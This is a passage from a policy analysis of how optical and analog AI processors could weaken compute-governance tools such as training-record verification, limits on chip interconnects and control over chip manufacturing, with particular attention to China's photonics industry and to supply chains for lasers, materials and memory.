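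4. They load the snapshot from the start of a stretch, train on the same data, and compare the result with the next snapshot.

Shavit suggests repeating the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because purely cryptographic proofs would take too much computing. Scher and Thiergart call such a cluster "a tall order".

The verifier can't require identical weights in the last step's comparison, because even GPUs can give slightly different answers if they add the same numbers in a different order. The verifier has to choose a tolerance wide enough to allow differences that arise without cheating, but narrow enough to expose a false record.

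An analog optical processor would need a much wider one, for two reasons. Noise is different each time, so its effects partly cancel out. The flaws of a particular device are the same each time, so their effects can add up. If $a$ is the random error per training step and $b$ the repeated one, both as fractions of the change that one step makes to the weights, the gap after $k$ steps could be about

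$$\varepsilon \approx a\sqrt{k} + bk$$

The errors of Meyer and colleagues' rack-mounted processor give a rough idea of the size. If each training step had the error of one of its matrix multiplications ($a = 0.19$) and repeated the part that remained after heavy averaging ($b = 0.03$), an honest record and an exact digital re-run would differ by:

| Steps in the stretch | From noise | From device flaws | Total, in steps' worth of training |
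|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 30 | 36 |

A verifier who checked 1,000 steps at a time would have to accept a gap as large as the one 36 steps of training could produce, and a developer might be able to fit some undeclared training into it. This is only an illustration, because errors in a multiplication don't carry over to the weights this simply, and training can amplify small differences or correct them. Better hardware would also shrink the numbers, as would correcting for known flaws, which was done on the MIT chip.

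Checking shorter stretches would help, but the developer would have to store more snapshots. Each snapshot of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up a terabyte. A run of 100,000 steps would need 100 terabytes of storage if the developer saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps, and 10,000 terabytes if it saved one every 10 steps.

A better solution may be to record what the optical core measured as well as the weights. With the MIT chip's training method, for example, the developer could record the two errors measured at each step and the seed that generated the random nudge. A digital computer could then recalculate every change to the weights almost exactly. The noise affects only the two recorded numbers, so it can't build up from one step to the next. The verifier would re-run some of the measurements and check that the differences averaged out over many steps, as genuine noise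 would. Nobody seems to have proposed this for governance, and for other training methods the core might produce far too many readings to store.

The neutral cluster wouldn't need optical processors. Digital chips can do the same multiplications, more slowly but without adding the flaws of a second optical device. The verifier would still need to know the first device's flaws, perhaps from its calibration data.

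If developers trained their models on analog optical processors, this method of measuring use would be weakened more than any other. Better algorithms hardly affect it. Distributed training makes it harder because the records are spread over many sites and the order in which updates arrive can change the result, but the verifier can at least ask the developer to log that order. If only inference moves to optical chips and training stays on electronic ones, the method works as well as it does now.

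### Limiting the links between chips

Regulators could make training impractical, rather than measure it, by limiting the speed of data exchange between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but it would be too slow for the corrections to the weights that chips have to share during training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

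According to Ansari, the US Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on limiting data transfer outside an approved group to 1 gigabyte per second. At four bytes per token, a link at that limit could carry 250 million tokens a second. But a full set of corrections for a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes and would take about 33 minutes to send, whereas GPUs that train in step exchange corrections roughly once a second.

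Faster processors would make this limit more effective, because the chips would sit idle for more of the time. If optical processors finished a training step in a tenth of a second, a 33-minute transfer would take as long as 20,000 steps instead of 2,000. But 128 very fast chips might be able to train a worrying model by themselves, so a regulator would have to define the group by its total performance and memory, not by the number of chips.

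Optical switches raise a different difficulty. In many data centres, data already travel between servers as light, but an ordinary switch converts the light to electrical signals, reads the address on each packet of data, and sends it on, and it can count the bytes as it does this. An all-optical switch only redirects the beam, for instance with tiny mirrors or interferometers. It doesn't read the packets, so it can't count the bytes.

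The count would have to move to the ends of the link, where network cards still turn light into data. The cards are in the owner's machines, so the regulator would have to secure them, much as it would have to secure a guarantee processor. Alternatively, the regulator could split off 1% of the light in the fibre and send it to its own receiver. The link would lose only about 0.04 decibels, which it could easily tolerate. The receiver would have to be fast enough to read the data, because a simple light detector shows that a link is on but not whether it is carrying corrections or idle signals.

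If two optical cores exchanged light directly, no network card would handle the data, and there might be no packets. A link with 64 channels, a billion values per second on each, and 8 bits of usable precision would carry the equivalent of 64 gigabytes per second, 64 times the proposed limit.

A physical rule would be simpler to enforce than a count. The regulator could allow only one slow electrical cable, and no optical fibre, through the wall of each group's enclosure. Inspectors could check this by eye, whatever the processors inside were made of. Ansari rates limits on a cluster's outside connections as near-term and limits built into the chips as speculative.

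Optical switching would therefore weaken limits that rely on counting traffic, but not physical limits. Distributed training is a much bigger challenge to both. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, using methods that exchange corrections less often. A group of chips computing one step per second behind a 1-gigabyte-per-second link could exchange a trillion-parameter model's corrections once every 2,000 steps without spending longer on sending than on computing. No published analysis gives a limit low enough to stop the largest training runs while still allowing ordinary scientific computing.

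## Would manufacturing still be a point of control?

A government that wants a meter, a sealed enclosure or a registered serial number on every accelerator has to make manufacturers comply. A few governments could do this with electronic accelerators because so few companies can make the chips. Older and much more common factories can make optical cores, so those governments would probably lose some of this power and China would gain some. Large models would still need memory and control chips that are hard to make, which limits the loss for now.

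### Why it helps to have few manufacturers

A leading GPU depends on a small number of suppliers. A designer such as Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, and the foundry prints the finest layers with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which delivers data much faster than ordinary memory. As of 2023, TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the manufacture of advanced logic chips, according to Ansari. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made nearly all high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

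The US government can give orders to Nvidia directly. It can also influence foreign foundries, because its export rules cover many chips that factories abroad make with American equipment or software. A foundry that ignored the rules could lose access to machines and spare parts it can't get elsewhere.

A rule is also easier to evade when there are many manufacturers, because a single one that refused to comply could supply developers who wanted accelerators without the mechanism. If each of $n$ manufacturers has an independent chance $p$ of complying, the chance that all of them comply is $p^n$. With $p$ at 95%, that chance is about 86% for three manufacturers and 21% for thirty. Real companies' decisions aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

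Governments can also act further up the supply chain. Ansari lists restrictions on lithography machines, high-purity silicon wafers and photomasks (the stencils for printing circuits). Satellite images and electricity records could show whether a factory that was supposed to close had done so.

Ansari warns that export controls will become less effective if chipmaking spreads to more companies. Developing and deploying on-chip mechanisms could take about as long as chipmaking stays concentrated in a few companies. Optical processors could end that concentration sooner, because a country might be able to make them without catching up in electronic chipmaking.

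### Older factories can make optical cores

Chipmakers describe a manufacturing process by its node, such as 7 nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors. Optical components gain much less from small features, because they have to fit the wavelength of the light. Many photonic chips use infrared light with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres in air. Silicon has a refractive index of about 3.5, so inside it the wavelength is

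$$\frac{1550}{3.5} \approx 443 \text{ nanometres}$$

and silicon waveguides are usually 400 to 500 nanometres wide. A factory doesn't need extreme ultraviolet light to print them.

The best-known example is ACCEL, a computer vision chip from Tsinghua University. CSIS cites reports from 2023 that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, manufactured it with a 180-nanometre process that was already decades old. Its designers claimed it was 3,000 times as fast as a top GPU in certain vision tasks, and 4 million times as energy-efficient. The tasks were narrow, though, and ACCEL isn't all-optical because it also uses analog electronics. At about the same time, Lightmatter reportedly paired 90-nanometre photonics with 12-nanometre electronics. The company claimed that the result beat Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, in some AI tasks.

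More recent products still use older nodes. In October 2026 the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) interviewed Zhang Hong, Lightelligence's chief financial officer. The interview, *对话曦智科技* (2026), reports that the company's photonic chips mainly use nodes of 45 nanometres and above, and that Lightelligence is helping leading Chinese foundries convert production lines to photonics. PACE 2 handles a 128-by-128 matrix, twice the width of the original PACE's. PACE 3 is meant to handle 256 by 256, the size of the example core that exceeded the US export threshold.

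The number of wafers needed could also be small. Reaching the US limit for data centres would take about 1,140 of those example cores. At the density of the Xidian mesh, each core would cover about 5,000 square millimetres, so about four would fit on a 200-millimetre wafer. The order would need about 285 wafers if every core worked, or about 2,850 if only one in ten did. A large factory using older processes can handle tens of thousands of wafers a month, mostly for products such as cars and appliances, so satellite images or electricity records would not reveal the order. An inspector who examined the photomasks might recognise a mesh of interferometers, although some telecommunications switches look similar.

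An old process can still be hard to use well. Suppose a flaw changes a waveguide's effective refractive index by $\Delta n = 0.001$ over a length $L$ of 100 micrometres. The wave then arrives with a phase error of

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{2\pi\,\Delta n\,L}{\lambda} = \frac{2\pi \times 0.001 \times 100}{1.55} \approx 0.41 \text{ radians}$$

or about 23 degrees. In the interferometer from the first section, that error could change the weights from 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.75 and 0.66. Calibration can correct much of this.

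*光计算来到商业化拐点，中国企业开始创造自己的“硬件彩票”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx (智东西), lists inconsistent manufacturing, temperature drift and noise among the reasons commercial use of optical computing still lags. Zhang told Wallstreetcn that it is hard to find a foundry that makes photonic chips cheaply and with a high yield, meaning most of them work, and he considers packaging them together with electronic chips even harder. Controls on the most advanced lithography machines wouldn't prevent a Chinese company from solving either problem.

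### China's plans and its sales

By 2023, prominent people in China were describing photonics as a way around US chip controls. CSIS quotes Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, as saying that photonic chips could let China "change lanes and overtake". The president of Sintone, a Beijing company that planned a photonic production line, reportedly noted that such chips don't need extreme ultraviolet machines. CSIS could not determine what happened to the line.

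The official evidence was weaker. China's 14th Five-Year Plan called for national laboratories in several fields, including photonics. An optics specialist spoke at a Politburo study session on scientific self-reliance that Xi Jinping chaired in February 2023, but CSIS calls this "highly circumstantial" evidence of interest in photonics as a way round the controls.

The programme has since produced more visible results. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's pilot factory in Wuxi announced its first six-inch wafers in June 2025, according to All About Industries' *China accelerates the chip race with new advancements in photonics*. The same article describes Meteor-1, a chip from a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai. The chip runs more than a hundred calculations in parallel, and its designers claim a peak of 2,560 trillion operations per second. If those are 8-bit operations, its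 TPP is about 20,500.

Shanghai opened a laboratory for integrated photonic computing chips on 10 June 2026. Stan describes it as a joint effort of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, called optical computing "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power". But *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he also said researchers have to overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the chips can reach their theoretical performance. He also considers the software and algorithms immature, according to All About Industries.

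A second Shanghai laboratory followed on 13 September. 喻 (2026) reports in *上海启动神经形态光计算与边缘智能重点实验室* that the laboratory will develop brain-inspired optical computing for factories, transport and communications. None of these uses requires a machine that can train a leading language model.

At least one Chinese start-up, 光啾科技, is working on all-optical processors. *OPC｜张江AI小镇，藏了个00后“追光者”* (小M, 2026) reports that the company, founded in 2024, uses a method called reservoir computing. An input disturbs a laser, whose light responds in a complicated, nonlinear way, and the company trains only the output layer that reads the response. It has six core staff, has completed one test fabrication and has delivered a first prototype.

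Lightelligence is much bigger, but its optical computing business is still small. The *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) from its listed company, Shanghai Xizhi Technology, shows 19.08 million yuan of revenue from optical computing. That is less than $3 million, the price of 100 high-end GPUs at $30,000 each, and some of it came from evaluation hardware. The company spent more than four times its total revenue on research and development.

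The company first used its PACE 2 computer to run the door-access system at its own offices. The photonic chip for PACE 3 is back from the factory, but the company still has to test the complete system. Investors' expectations far exceed its sales. Stan reports that the shares rose roughly 380% on their first day of trading in April.

Lightelligence's founder, Shen Yichen, predicts that silicon photonic chips will make up over 30% of the chips in computing centres within five years, up from less than 3%, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *'Shanghai takes the lead'* (2026). Silicon photonic chips include those that only carry data between GPUs, so this isn't a forecast that optical processors will replace GPUs. Optical connections between GPUs brought in 76% of Lightelligence's revenue in the first half of 2026.

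### Lasers and materials as new narrow points

Optical processors need parts that GPUs do not, and some of these have few suppliers. The scarcest lasers at present are electro-absorption modulated lasers, which combine a laser and a fast modulator on one chip. LEDinside names only five suppliers: Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom of the United States, and Mitsubishi and Sumitomo of Japan. It also cites a finding by the research firm TrendForce that Nvidia had reserved so much capacity that lead times stretched beyond 2027. Demand exceeded Lumentum's capacity by roughly 30% in 2025, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026). China has only about 4% of the market for particularly fast laser chips, according to All About Industries.

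American and Japanese controls look promising only for optical cores that need these lasers, and many don't. A mesh of interferometers has its own modulators, so it can use a plain laser that shines continuously. China is much stronger in that type. By one industry estimate, a Chinese manufacturer was the world's second-largest supplier of laser chips for silicon-photonics connections in 2025, and it has the capacity to make about 10 million continuous lasers.

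Lightmatter's Envise package uses 1.6 watts of optical power, and common continuous lasers emit 50 to 100 milliwatts, so one package would need roughly 16 to 32 lasers. A thousand packages would need at most 32,000, or 0.3% of one laser manufacturer's capacity. A government would find it very hard to notice such an order among sales to the telecommunications industry.

Existing export controls don't help much either. The US and EU lists have long covered single-mode semiconductor lasers only above 0.5 or 1.5 watts, depending on the wavelength. Items that are subject to the US rules but match no entry on the list are classed as EAR99, according to the eCFR, and most can ship without a licence unless the buyer, destination or use is restricted. Some all-optical designs need more unusual lasers, such as the pulsing ones in the Xidian chip or the intense source on the Tongji bench, but Chinese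 universities built both systems.

Materials may give China the stronger position. Most lasers for these wavelengths are made from indium phosphide, which is in short supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*. China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for it in February 2025. AXT, a Californian company, needs these licences too because it makes its indium phosphide wafers in China. China also has about 42% of the world's capacity for thin-film lithium niobate, All About Industries reports. This material is useful for fast modulators because an electric field changes how quickly light travels through it.

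The United States has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese photonics. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that the Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers, the modules that convert data between electricity and light. American buyers are the biggest customers for China's photonic hardware, so the ban would hurt both countries. It would do little to stop China from making optical processors for itself.

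No country has a monopoly on making photonic chips. GlobalFoundries in the United States, Tower Semiconductor in Israel and TSMC in Taiwan all offer silicon photonics, and Chinese foundries are adding it. Packaging could be more of a chokepoint, because few companies have the experience it requires. Lightelligence, founded in Boston in 2017, gained much of that experience outside China but began moving its main team there in 2023, so the United States can no longer keep that knowledge within its borders.

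### Memory and control chips

Large models give the countries that now dominate chipmaking their best chance of keeping control, because a processor with an optical core would still have to fetch the model's weights from memory. Suppose a language model uses 100 billion one-byte weights for each token, and one user wants 50 tokens per second. The memory must then deliver 5 trillion bytes per second, while an H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion. Serving many users together reduces the bandwidth needed per user, because the processor can use each weight several times before replacing it.

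Loading the weights into the core is just as difficult. A 256-channel core holds 65,536 weights, so it would need about 1.5 million reloads to run through the model once. Meyer and colleagues' processor takes 62 milliseconds per reload. At that speed, a single token would take about 26 hours, and a thousand cores sharing the work would still need about 95 seconds. A practical machine would therefore need much faster converters and control chips, as well as high-bandwidth memory.

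The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced export controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. These controls could restrict a Chinese optical processor for large models even if every photonic part came from China. Wallstreetcn reports that PACE 3, which Lightelligence designed for such models, will have more memory than its predecessors. But China is trying to make advanced memory itself, and the controls would lose most of their effect if it succeeded at scale.

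Control chips are a weaker barrier. In 2020 Shen said that photonics would let his company use 28-nanometre electronics to get the effect of 7-nanometre chips. CSIS considers 28-nanometre production well within China's abilities, and it falls outside the US presumption for foundry chips, which starts at 16/14 nanometres. Shen was promoting his own company, and Lightmatter chose a 12-nanometre process for the same kind of work, so it isn't clear to what extent older electronics would suffice.

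A shift from hybrid to all-optical processors would make older electronics more practical, because the signal would no longer be converted between light and electricity at every layer. In a ten-layer processor, the electronics could run at a tenth of the speed for the same amount of optical arithmetic, provided the weights stayed in place. Processors that keep their weights in place can hold only small models so far, so memory remains the better point of control for large ones.

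### Who would have the power to impose mechanisms

The answer differs from one type of machine to another. The following table is an inference from the supply chains above:

| Machine | Hardest part to obtain | Who could impose a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid processor for large models | High-bandwidth memory and fast control chips | The United States and its allies for now; China on its own manufacturers |
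| All-optical inference processor with adjustable weights | Accurate photonic chips and good packaging | Each state on its own foundries and packaging companies |
| Layer with fixed weights | The pattern itself | Perhaps nobody, if many workshops learn to make it |
| Fully optical computer | Large optical memory, which does not exist yet | Whichever states have the first manufacturers |

The United States and its allies would still be able to impose governance mechanisms on their own companies, including Nvidia, Lightmatter and the Western photonic foundries, whether their chips used electrons or light. They could lose their power over other countries, which depends on those countries needing chips and machines that only a few allied companies make. That need has mostly gone already for small all-optical processors, because Chinese laboratories can design them and Chinese foundries can make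 the photonic parts.

Some of the power would pass to China. Its optical computing industry is still small, and Lightelligence is by far its most prominent company, so the government could require a guarantee processor in every large optical machine more easily now than after dozens of competitors had appeared. It could also use its export licences for indium phosphide to put conditions on foreign laser makers, though Japanese producers would limit its leverage. Nothing in China's public plans for photonics suggests that it intends to do either.

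If China made its own processors, the United States would find it harder to impose control mechanisms alone, but a negotiated system might be more acceptable. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote shutdown, because it would give a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, power over their infrastructure. China would have less to fear from that power, and could offer controls on its own manufacturers in return. But it would also have less to gain from an agreement, and might not want American inspectors to check processors it had developed partly to escape American controls.
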